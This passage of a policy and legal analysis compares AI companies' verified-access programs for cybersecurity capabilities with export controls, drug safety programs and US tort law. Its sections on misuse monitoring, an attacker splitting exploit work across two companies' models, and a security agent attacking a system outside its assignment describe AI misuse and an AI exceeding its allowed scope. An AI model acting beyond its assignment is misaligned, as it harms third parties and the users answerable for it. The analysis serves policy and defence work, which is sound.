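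Physical inspections can fail too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "High", but recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and verify the identity of the people showing them around.

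BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so it depends on exporters to do much of the screening. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap* that BIS is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That is likely to be hardest on small exporters, who have fewer lawyers to work out what the rules require.

### Cloud customers and AI models

In January 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models. Heim and colleagues explain that this reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The proposal also rested on a 2021 order, so the revocation didn't by itself end it, but it is unclear whether BIS still plans to finish the rule.

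The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since taken a different approach to remote computing. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

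Data centers must now look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Those already serving the affected companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. It also now requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this requirement.

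These controls apply to chips and computing power, so they don't create a general system for deciding who may use a finished model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also required a license for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November, so the requirement appears to be gone. The June order shows that the government can still restrict a particular model by instructing its developer.

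A new licensing system for model weights would face at least two difficulties. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

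### Licenses and company programs compared

| | Export controls | A company's verified-access program |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Published regulations | Company policy |
| Routine decisions | The exporter judges whether an exception applies | The AI company approves each applicant |
| What permission covers | A particular item, recipient and use | An account, for a range of tasks |
| Visibility after release | The exporter often can't see what the recipient does | The company can monitor requests |
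| Response to misuse | Civil penalties or criminal prosecution | Immediate loss of access |

Public comment is the most useful part of export control for AI companies to copy. BIS didn't realize that its 2015 draft covered several defensive tools until people outside the government read it and objected. Applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs usually see the rules only when they take effect. The companies could publish drafts of major changes and take comments for a few weeks, except in emergencies.

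AI providers would have to move faster than governments did. More than eight years passed between the Wassenaar decision in 2013 and the US rules in 2022. At that pace, attackers would get a sensitive capability from open-weight models long before a rule took effect.

AI companies also have less need to get every approval right. A company that exports a penetration-testing tool may never learn that its customer has used it against journalists, and can't easily take it back. An AI company may notice suspicious requests and can refuse the next one. AI companies therefore have a reason to accept weaker proof from small applicants than an exporter would, at least for moderately sensitive tasks.

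### Exempting an activity instead of certifying a person

Small defenders often benefit more from an exemption for certain activities than from a process that verifies their identity. An exemption requires no passport, employer or waiting period, and it doesn't create a list of approved people. It also covers someone who needs help just once, such as with a suspicious file. Anthropic's open access to code review already works this way.

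Malware analysis is harder to exempt. The export exemptions are fairly safe because of who receives the information. A bug report, for example, carries little risk when it goes to the phone maker. When the volunteer asks a model to explain a piece of spyware, the answer goes to her, and the AI company can't see whether she is a safe recipient.

An AI company could get some of the same protection by controlling where the answer goes. For example, it could let anyone upload a suspicious file and learn whether it is spyware, what the signs of infection are and how to remove it. The company would send details of the flaw that the spyware exploits only to the phone's maker. An attacker could use the service to find out whether the model detects their spyware, but wouldn't get an exploit from it.

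This would handle many of the helpline's cases, but the nonprofit that runs simulated attacks would gain almost nothing, because it needs working exploits. It would also do less for the freelance researcher, who wants to know how the spyware works even when no particular phone needs cleaning. The export exemptions have the same limit. Commenters told BIS in 2021 that researchers also share information to prevent future incidents or for reasons unrelated to a specific repair. BIS replied that much of this information wasn't controlled anyway and promised more guidance, but it didn't widen the definitions.

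An exemption can also shift work and risk onto the people it is supposed to help. Under ACE, an exporter who misreads the conditions may break the law, and Martin and Willis found the 2015 draft too confusing even for a company with in-house lawyers. An AI company can largely spare its users this problem by having its software check whether a request qualifies. If the software makes a mistake, an honest user gets a refusal and can still apply for verified access. Exempting routine cases would also give reviewers more time for applicants like the nonprofit.

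## What controlled access to medicines shows about gates and their side effects

Controls on medicines show more clearly than export controls how a gate harms the people it is meant to let through. Regulators can count the patients a drug harmed and, less precisely, those who went without it. In the United States, such evidence has led regulators to loosen one safety program and end another. Some drug makers have also used safety rules against competitors, and some approved distributors have ignored signs of misuse.

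### Three gates

Controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, have medical uses but can cause addiction, and some people sell them illegally. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, nearly everyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Doctors need a state license before they can register, and they must renew the registration every three years. The law sorts the drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. A registration covers only the schedules listed on it, much as approval for one tier of AI capabilities doesn't give access to the next.

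Other drugs are dangerous even when nobody intends harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for these drugs. FDA's *Changes to Third-Party Vendors for Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2023) explains that some of these programs only provide information about risks. Stricter ones require prescribers to have particular training, patients to have regular tests, or pharmacies to see proof of safe conditions before they dispense the drug. Manufacturers often hire an outside company, called a REMS administrator, to run the program's database and website.

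Expanded access lets patients with a serious disease take an unapproved drug if they have no satisfactory treatment and can't join a trial. The patient's doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug, and the manufacturer may refuse. If it agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA, and an ethics board reviews the plan. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize treatment by phone and receive the paperwork up to 15 working days later.

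The US Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 such requests over four years, though that figure excludes patients whom manufacturers had already turned down. An AI company could copy the emergency route for a defender who is under attack and can't wait weeks for a review. It could approve access for one incident and a short list of systems, then collect the usual evidence afterward.

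| Gate | Subject of the check | Who checks | Who carries the duty afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers | The DEA, alongside state licensing bodies | Each registrant, for its own records, security and conduct |
| Strict REMS | Prescribers, pharmacies and often patients | The manufacturers, under a plan the FDA approves | The manufacturers, who must make sure the others comply |
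| Expanded access | One patient's condition and treatment plan | The manufacturer, the FDA and an ethics board | The treating doctor, who monitors the patient and reports serious side effects |

A REMS is the closest match to a verified-access program because, in both, a private company controls access to its own product. But the FDA decides whether a drug needs a REMS and must approve changes to its requirements, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI make most of these decisions themselves.

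### The iPLEDGE lockout

Isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, treats severe acne but can cause life-threatening birth defects. Its REMS, iPLEDGE, covers every manufacturer's version. Until recently, a patient who could become pregnant had to enroll, test negative for pregnancy, and spend at least 30 days using two forms of contraception or abstaining from sex. She then took a second test, her doctor recorded the result, and she answered online questions about the risks. The pharmacy had to get authorization from iPLEDGE and dispense the drug within seven days of the test. Most of these steps recurred every month.

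In 2021, the company that ran iPLEDGE decided to leave the business. The manufacturers moved the system to a new company, shutting it down on the night of Friday, December 10, and reopening it on Monday. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* shows that they changed several other things at the same time. Doctors had to assign every current patient to a new risk category at their first login, and pharmacists lost the software they had used to get authorizations.

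Many people couldn't log in. At a hearing, a representative of the manufacturers said that the old passwords were encrypted and couldn't be transferred to the new system (FDA, 2023). Users could instead identify themselves with a "date of personal significance" they had chosen when they joined, but many had forgotten it.

The call center received nearly 1.7 million calls on the first day. That is more than five times the number of new patients enrolled in the previous ten months, so many of the calls must have been repeats. Laura Bush, a physician assistant, told Bloomberg Law that she called 22 times without getting an answer (*Accutane Scripts Stalled for Weeks After Safety System Revamp*, 2022). The manufacturers began adding call-center staff only in mid-January. Letting doctors email login links to their patients helped most, and access mostly returned within four to eight weeks.

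The program's rules made the lockout worse. A patient who missed the seven-day window for her first prescription had to wait at least 19 days after her last test before taking another. An eight-day login problem could therefore delay her treatment by nearly three weeks.

According to *Advocating for you*, an article from the American Academy of Dermatology, the group warned the manufacturers of trouble as soon as they announced the switch in October. The FDA couldn't repair the system itself because it sets the requirement but doesn't run the programs. It proposed two temporary solutions in the following weeks, but the manufacturers replied that they couldn't put either in place quickly.

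#### What happens when the gate breaks

The REMS for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, had failed in a similar way four weeks earlier, when a new administrator took over and made doctors and pharmacists certify again. In that case, FDA let pharmacists dispense the drug without an authorization and let wholesalers ship it without confirming that the buyer had enrolled. FDA warned that stopping clozapine abruptly could cause significant complications.

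In engineering terms, the clozapine gate failed open and the isotretinoin gate failed closed. Both choices are defensible, because a week without clozapine can be dangerous, while a week without acne treatment is usually less harmful than exposing a fetus to isotretinoin. But officials made these choices after patients had already lost access.

AI companies should test a gate before they enforce it and decide in advance what access to allow if it breaks. When OpenAI asked Daybreak users to verify again in August, some couldn't regain their access. A safer procedure would move users to the new check in small groups, starting with a few volunteers and small nonprofits that have no technical support of their own. Each user would keep the old access until the new login worked. If the check stopped working, existing users of the lower tiers could continue under closer monitoring, while the company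 paused new approvals and access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic could do this with the stricter sign-in rules that start on December 15. It could count how many small organizations have completed the change and delay enforcement for those with a documented technical problem.

After the two failures, Congress told the FDA to ask how it should review changes of administrator. The agency's questions in 2023 covered trials with real users, checks that data would transfer correctly, plans for system failures and measures of success. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that some respondents argued a restrictive approach could itself limit patients' access. Similarly, an AI company that can't easily replace a poor identity-check vendor may keep using it.

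### Whether a gate still earns its cost

The manufacturers have a reasonable case that iPLEDGE prevents harm. IPMG, the group of companies that runs the program, reports in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) fewer than one pregnancy a year per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and had received at least one authorization. In Canada, which relies on education and doesn't check compliance, researchers estimated 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 female patients during treatment. iPLEDGE also detected at least 516 pregnancies before patients received their first dose.

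The gap with Canada probably overstates the program's effect, because the Canadian study covered a whole group of patients from 1996 to 2011, while iPLEDGE counts only the pregnancies reported to it. But the 516 early detections are direct evidence of that effect, since each patient had passed a first test and might otherwise have started the drug while pregnant.

The side effects are harder to measure. *Administrative Burden of iPLEDGE* (2022) cites a 29% fall in isotretinoin prescriptions in the two years after the program began. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unwise, but not all of them were. *Equity Evaluation* cites a survey of 510 dermatologists in which about 30% said they had sometimes not prescribed the drug for severe acne because of the paperwork.

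The burden also fell unevenly. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* found that non-white patients were more likely than white patients to have their treatment interrupted or stopped early. The most common reasons for delays and interruptions were practical ones, such as computer problems, missed collection windows and late tests. Some patients found the same rules harder to follow. Small organizations have the same difficulty with verified-access programs when a uniform rule requires staff time they can't spare.

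#### The 19-day wait

Some parts of a gate may be worth keeping even if others aren't. The manufacturers defended the 19-day wait because it had caught at least 12 pregnancies over about five years. John Barbieri, a dermatologist who spoke at the 2023 hearing, replied that the timing was based on a regular monthly cycle, which many patients don't have. Others pointed out that patients often missed the window because of insurance problems or delayed orders.

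Most of the FDA's advisers voted to change the wait, but they couldn't agree on whether to shorten it or abolish it. MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reports that the advisers repeatedly cited a lack of data. The program had counted some of the pregnancies it caught, but they also needed to know how many patients the wait had delayed or driven away, and how many of the 12 cases a prompt second test would have caught.

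In November 2023, the FDA ordered the manufacturers to remove the wait and require a new test in a medical setting instead. It also ended monthly records of counseling for patients who can't become pregnant. The FDA approved the final changes in February 2026, and they were due to take effect that August, more than three years after the hearing.

#### The end of the clozapine program

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that doesn't respond to other treatments. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. After eight patients in Finland died in the 1970s, the United States approved the drug in 1989 only with mandatory blood tests. The FDA safety program that took over in 2015, called a REMS, required doctors to report the results before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. Patients had tests weekly for six months,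 every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

In 2023, the FDA began a full review of whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how closely they followed the testing schedule (FDA, 2025). Its studies drew on 20 years of data from several types of health system. They found that the risk remained, but that medical training and guidelines had spread the knowledge the program was meant to enforce.

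The FDA asked its advisers how confident they were that doctors would continue the tests without the program (FDA, 2024). The advisers then voted 14 to 1 that reporting the results wasn't necessary for safe use, and by the same margin that mandatory education wasn't either (Healio, 2024). One adviser, Sascha Dublin, hoped for better monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024). The advisers had also heard from patients and doctors about the harm from delays, which included hospitalizations and some suicide attempts, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*.

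The FDA announced in *Information on Clozapine* on February 24, 2025, that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the Clozapine REMS program. It formally ended the program in June but still recommends the blood tests. Kuntz (2025) notes in *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* that the prescriber alone now decides whether the drug is appropriate.

Many doctors who used the program liked it. Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, surveyed 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine. About two-thirds said the benefits of certification outweighed the drawbacks, and slightly more said the same of the blood tests. But 60% said the testing requirement often delayed treatment. The survey also left out doctors who didn't prescribe clozapine, some of whom may have avoided it because they disliked the program. An AI company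 that surveyed only its approved users would likewise miss the people its gate had kept out.

It is still unclear how much the program limited access. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of about 200,000 US patients before and after March 2025.

| Monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New clozapine prescriptions per 10,000 person-months | 9.86 | 14.99 |
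| Patients with a new clozapine prescription | 154 | 140 |
| Share of patients with a current clozapine prescription | 6% | 7% |

The rate of new prescriptions rose by about half even though fewer people started the drug, so the group used to calculate the rate must have shrunk, by about 40% based on the figures. The researchers interpret the higher rate as a gradual rise in prescribing, but it could partly reflect which patients remained in the database. The study also doesn't measure neutropenia, so it can't show whether patients are as safe as before.

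Even if the whole increase is real, most patients who might benefit from clozapine still don't get it. Removing a gate doesn't provide more doctors who are confident with the drug, just as giving a water utility access to a model doesn't provide it with staff.

AI companies should give each requirement a review date and collect the evidence that the review will need. Anthropic, for example, requires small firms to have two certified testers. To judge that rule, Anthropic would need to know how many applicants it rejects under this rule, how many of them were honest, and whether approved firms with two certified testers misuse their access less than firms approved on other evidence. It could also waive the rule for a random sample of otherwise strong applicants, give them limited access and compare the results. Without a review date, a rule can last long after the original reason for it has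 weakened. The clozapine REMS lasted almost ten years, and mandatory testing began 26 years before it.

### Safety restrictions and competitors

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug works in the body like the brand-name original. To test this, the company needs samples of the original, which it would normally buy from a wholesaler. Under a strict REMS, wholesalers can supply only certified pharmacies, so the company has to ask the brand-name manufacturer, its future competitor, for samples.

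Some manufacturers refused to supply samples to generic companies, citing safety. The best-known dispute concerned Celgene's thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, which doctors now use to treat a blood cancer. Mylan, a generic company, began seeking samples in 2004 and sued in 2014. Celgene argued that it had legitimate safety concerns and no duty to help a competitor. It settled for $62 million in 2019, so no court finally decided who was right. By 2018, the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that had trouble getting samples of various drugs.

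The 2007 law that created REMS forbade manufacturers to use the restrictions to block or delay generic drugs, but it gave generic companies no quick way to enforce the ban. Congress added one in the CREATES Act of December 2019. For a drug with a strict REMS, the generic company first gets the FDA to confirm that its tests will be safe. The manufacturer then has 31 days to provide enough samples on ordinary commercial terms. If the manufacturer doesn't, the generic company can sue, and a court can order the sale and impose a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay.

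The act works by taking the safety judgment away from the company that profits from a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position when a security company applies for restricted access, because both also sell security products. An AI company could reject a competitor's application as too risky, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. The same problem arises when a researcher wants to test the company's safeguards and might publish embarrassing results.

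The medicines case shows that a gatekeeper can have this motive, but it doesn't show that either AI company has acted on it. An AI company has a better reason for caution than a drug maker, because a competitor with access could use the model's answers to train its own model. A fair rule would let the company forbid such copying and monitor for it, but not reject an applicant just for being a competitor. An outside body could assess the competitor's security, as the FDA does for generic companies. The AI company would have to decide within a fixed time and give written reasons.

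### Opioid distributors and suspicious orders

Every legal distributor of opioids in the United States has a DEA registration. Since the 1970s, federal rules have also required distributors to watch for suspicious orders from pharmacies and report them to the DEA. The rules define these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

McKesson, one of the largest distributors, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013. It reported only 16 of them as suspicious, according to the US Justice Department, and all 16 were connected to a single episode involving a customer that McKesson had recently dropped. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar allegations. In 2017 it paid another $150 million and agreed to suspend sales of controlled drugs from several distribution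 centers.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor in Ohio, had software that held unusual orders. Its employees often released these orders without properly investigating them, or reduced or canceled them without telling the DEA. The DEA revoked the company's registration in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2017. The court accepted that once a distributor has reason to suspect an order, it must either resolve the suspicion or report the order.

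The distributors had passed the gate, and Masters even had a working alarm. The failure came after the alarm, when an employee had to delay a sale and question a customer. AI companies also earn money from use, so their reviewers could face similar pressure.

In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the regulator, the DEA, had been slow to respond to the rise in opioid misuse and hadn't made full use of its data or its strongest enforcement powers. Manufacturers and distributors were already reporting their opioid sales to the DEA, so a lack of records wasn't the problem.

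A pharmacy could also split a large order among several distributors so that each saw an ordinary amount. Congress addressed this in 2018 by requiring the DEA to tell distributors how many others supplied a pharmacy and how much it received in total, without naming the others. An attacker with two approved accounts could similarly use Anthropic's model to find a software flaw and OpenAI's to write the exploit. The companies could warn each other about accounts under investigation, though a shared list of users would create new privacy risks.

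Monitoring after admission therefore needs a rule for what happens after an alert. Reviewers should either record why an alert was harmless or restrict the account, and someone outside the sales department should recheck a sample of the alerts they dismissed. The company could publish the number of alerts, investigations and restrictions for each tier. A figure like one in 100,000 would give outsiders reason to look more closely.

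Strict monitoring has side effects too. After the distributors settled thousands of opioid lawsuits, they put tighter limits on pharmacies, and *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that some patients couldn't fill legitimate prescriptions. Unusual activity is also a poor sign of misuse during an emergency. If a government attacks dozens of activists in one week, the helpline's malware analysis will suddenly increase, and an automatic cutoff would stop its work when its clients need it most. A quick call to the helpline's named contact would be a better first response.

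### Where the comparison fails

#### Drugs are physical

Investigators can look for missing controlled drugs by comparing a pharmacy's stock with its records. Pharmacies and other registrants must count these drugs at least every two years and report thefts. An AI company has no equivalent stock to check, because supplying an answer uses nothing up, and the answer can then spread without limit. Quantity is also a weaker warning sign of AI misuse, because an attacker may need only one working exploit, while a pharmacy needs many pills to supply an illegal market.

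In another respect, AI companies can see more than drug distributors can. A distributor knows how many pills a pharmacy ordered but not what each patient did with them. An AI company that retains data can read the request and the answer, and can stop in the middle of a suspicious conversation.

#### Doctors have public licenses

State medical boards license doctors and can investigate complaints and discipline them. Before revoking a doctor's registration, the DEA must normally state its reasons and offer a hearing, and the doctor can appeal the decision to a federal court. The DEA can suspend a registration immediately only if it finds an imminent danger to the public. Applicants to the CVP and Daybreak have no comparable rights, and security work has no universal license that an AI company could check.

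The doctor also acts as an intermediary between the drug and the patient, and US courts have based a liability rule on that role. She examines the patient, decides whether the drug is suitable and watches for side effects. A verified AI user usually decides what to request and acts on the answer herself, so no independent professional reviews either step.

#### A patient's benefit is easier to measure

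Researchers can compare patients who take clozapine with similar patients who don't, and count how many return to the hospital. The benefits of a defender's work are harder to measure because success often means that an attack never happens. If the helpline removes spyware from a client's phone, nobody can be sure what the attacker would have done next. An AI company can count the flaws that users fix or the infected devices they clean, but it can't easily convert those counts into harm avoided. A review like the one for clozapine would have weaker evidence on the benefits of access, and could favor restrictions simply because misuse is easier to see.

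The harms also differ. Most REMS requirements guard against accidental harm, such as a drug lowering a patient's white blood cell count. Attackers adapt to the checks meant to stop them, so AI companies can't judge a check only by its past results. But people who mean no harm also get around burdensome rules. When the FDA allowed home pregnancy tests during the Covid-19 pandemic, the iPLEDGE manufacturers complained that patients were falsifying the results at "an unacceptable rate". If a verified-access program is slow or confusing, honest colleagues might likewise share one approved login, and the company would lose track of who was using it.

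## Who answers when verified access is misused

If colleagues share an approved login or someone steals it, the AI company may not know who typed a harmful request. Its contract still makes the customer responsible, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. If an attacker uses a verified account to shut down a hospital, the hospital's rights depend on tort law, which decides when people must compensate others for harm outside a contract. Courts have barely begun to apply tort law to AI.

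### What users agree to

Applicants take on responsibilities before they are approved, because they must attest to their security controls, and in-house testing teams must confirm that someone authorizes each test. OpenAI lets organizations attest that their single sign-on resists phishing instead of turning on the extra account security it requires of individuals. If an attestation is false, the AI company can withdraw access. An injured person's lawyer could also cite the false attestation as evidence that the organization knew which precautions to take.

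OpenAI makes approved users responsible for keeping their work within the approved scope. A company that serves clients through the CVP must give Anthropic the name and title of an officer who signs off, and accept a separate partner addendum. In October, Anthropic asked providers of managed services to confirm six security commitments. An officer who signs for an organization usually doesn't become personally liable, but the signature makes it hard for the organization to claim that nobody senior knew about the service.

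Users may also have to answer for what an AI agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising "dots" and related agentic features, and for the actions those features take. If the same rule covers security agents, a user would have to answer for an agent's attack on a system outside its assignment, even though she never requested it.

### Indemnities and liability caps

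An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and a liability cap limits what one party can owe the other. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require API customers to defend Anthropic against certain third-party claims and pay any judgment. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individuals, contain a broader indemnity. The table compares these terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses.

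| | Anthropic, commercial | Anthropic, individuals | OpenAI, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for account activity | Customer, for all of it | User, for all of it | Customer, for all of it |
| Claims the customer must cover | Third-party claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks certain rules | Almost any loss connected with the person's use or alleged use | Third-party claims about use that violates the agreement, or about the customer's content or applications |
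| Most the AI company owes the customer | 12 months' fees, apart from indemnities | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments, apart from indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |
| Cap on the customer's indemnity | None | None | None |

ConductAtlas (2026) reports that a newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. A clause ConductAtlas recorded this year keeps the same exceptions to the cap. For individual users, ConductAtlas records a cap of $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater.

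Suppose a nonprofit pays Anthropic $3,000 a year, and a hospital wins $5 million from Anthropic over misuse of the nonprofit's account. If the indemnity applies, the nonprofit owes Anthropic the full $5 million plus Anthropic's defense costs. If Anthropic's own mistake costs the nonprofit $5 million, the nonprofit can usually recover no more than $3,000. A nonprofit that used only donated credits might recover nothing, because the cap depends on the fees it paid.

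Both companies also indemnify business customers, but mainly against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. That doesn't help a customer if a thief uses its account to attack a hospital. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending a service, so a helpline that loses access during an attack probably couldn't claim its losses.

#### Whether the indemnity covers theft

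Anthropic's commercial indemnity covers misuse by the customer or its "Users", meaning the customer's own clients and end users. A thief is arguably neither the customer nor a User, but Anthropic could reply that the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's indemnity would be easier to apply to a thief's misuse because it covers claims related to "use of the Services in violation of this Agreement" without specifying whose use.

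Anthropic's customers don't have to cover claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. These exceptions don't include ordinary negligence. But California law governs the contracts of most customers outside Europe, and California courts generally require explicit wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. A nonprofit would therefore have a good argument against paying if Anthropic's staff ignored a clear warning. It would normally have to make that argument in private arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin if it is in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

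### What the hospital could argue

The hospital didn't agree to any of these terms, so the caps can't reduce what it recovers. To recover anything, it must persuade a court that the AI company, or someone else, is legally responsible. The indemnity matters only afterward, when the AI company tries to pass its loss on to the customer.

#### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and a kind of harm that the law compensates. Duty is the hardest part because US courts seldom hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless it had a special relationship with one of the people involved or its own conduct created the risk.

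In 2022, a California appeals court applied this principle in a case brought by women who had been attacked by men posing as Uber drivers. It ruled that Uber had no duty to protect them, because such attacks weren't a necessary part of how its app worked. An AI company could make the same argument about a thief who impersonates a customer. The hospital would answer that Uber's app didn't carry out the assault, whereas the model wrote the exploit. The difference is significant, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

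The claim could also fail on causation. If the attacker could have got an equally good exploit from an open-weight model, better screening might not have prevented the attack.

The type of harm matters too, because many US courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue from canceled appointments. A patient injured because the hospital couldn't treat her in time would have a stronger claim than the hospital.

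#### Negligent entrustment

This rule covers someone who hands over a dangerous thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual examples are cars and guns. In 2016, Missouri's supreme court let a mother sue a gun shop that had sold her daughter a pistol days after the mother phoned to warn that her daughter was mentally ill. The daughter had used the pistol to kill her father.

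The rule doesn't fit a stolen account well, because the AI company entrusted the model to the customer, not the thief. It fits better when a company approves an applicant despite clear warning signs. But courts have mostly applied the rule to physical objects, and the company could argue that access to a hosted model is a service.

The rule could also discourage careful screening. A company that asks applicants more questions has more reason to know about danger, so a company worried about lawsuits might ask fewer.

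#### A duty created by screening

Under the usual US rule, a person who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognize as necessary to protect others must perform it with reasonable care. A person who fails to do so is liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over someone else's duty to the victim, or if someone relied on them.

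The hospital probably didn't rely on Anthropic's checks. It wouldn't have left its computers unpatched because it trusted the CVP. Its better argument is that the program increased the risk, since Anthropic loosened its safeguards based on a check it did badly. Anthropic would respond that its screening reduced the risk compared with giving everyone the same access. The result could depend on which comparison the court chose.

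Banks provide the nearest precedent, and it favors AI companies. US courts have generally held that banks don't owe noncustomers a duty to detect a customer's fraud, despite banks' know-your-customer obligations. Some courts make an exception when a bank learns that a customer who holds money on others' behalf is stealing it. By analogy, an AI company's legal risk would be greatest after it has learned of misuse.

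#### Learned intermediaries and sophisticated users

Both defenses apply when a manufacturer is accused of failing to warn someone. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient too, because the doctor can explain the risk.

The closest match in AI is a managed security service, whose trained staff review the model's work before a client receives it. If a client says nobody warned her that a repair might erase her files, the AI company could argue that it warned the provider. But security providers have no universal license or professional duty like a doctor's, so a court might refuse to extend the rule.

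Under the sophisticated-user defense, a manufacturer doesn't have to warn trained users about dangers they should already know. California's supreme court accepted this defense in 2008 against an air-conditioning technician who said a manufacturer hadn't warned him about toxic gas from heated refrigerant. A verified penetration tester who crashes her own network with an exploit might face the same defense, and her approved application would be good evidence of her expertise.

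Neither defense would help much against the hospital, because it isn't complaining about a missing warning.

#### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the injured person never bought it. In the United States, the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused physical injury or damage to other property. To prove a design defect in many states, they must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

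For a stolen account, the alternative might be a login session that works on only one device. The AI company could reply that few websites offer such sessions yet. It could also argue that loosened safeguards aren't a defect, because verified defenders asked for them.

The bigger question is whether a model's answer is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. It held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. An exploit is also text, but it can run as software, so the court's reasoning may not apply to it.

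### The law in December 2026

The clearest change is in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud. The old rules still cover earlier products, so a model released in November 2026 may not be covered by the new ones unless a later update substantially changes it.

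Under the new rules, an injured patient wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and harmed her. A court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, in some cases, presume that the product was defective. The company couldn't use a contract to exclude her claim, and a criminal's contribution to the harm wouldn't reduce the company's liability.

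But only natural persons can claim compensation, so the hospital couldn't recover its own losses. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. An AI company could therefore argue that an exploit is information, while the patient would focus on a defect in the service, such as weak protection against stolen sessions. A second proposed EU law would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

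Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to developer liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defects. The RISE Act would protect developers from liability for mistakes that professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, make while using AI, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. The RISE Act's premise resembles the learned-intermediary rule. Security researchers might not count as professionals under the RISE Act because many have no license. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January.

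Several states have passed laws on advanced AI, but these do little for an injured hospital:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give victims a new right to sue.
- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and also leaves enforcement to the state.
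- California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't responsible because it acted autonomously. It applies to users as well as developers, so a nonprofit whose agent attacked the wrong network couldn't use that excuse either.

The best-known lawsuits against AI companies concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their own users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide, insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 for negligence and product liability. Neither case decides what an AI company owes to the victim of a cyberattack.

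### A stolen account and a hospital

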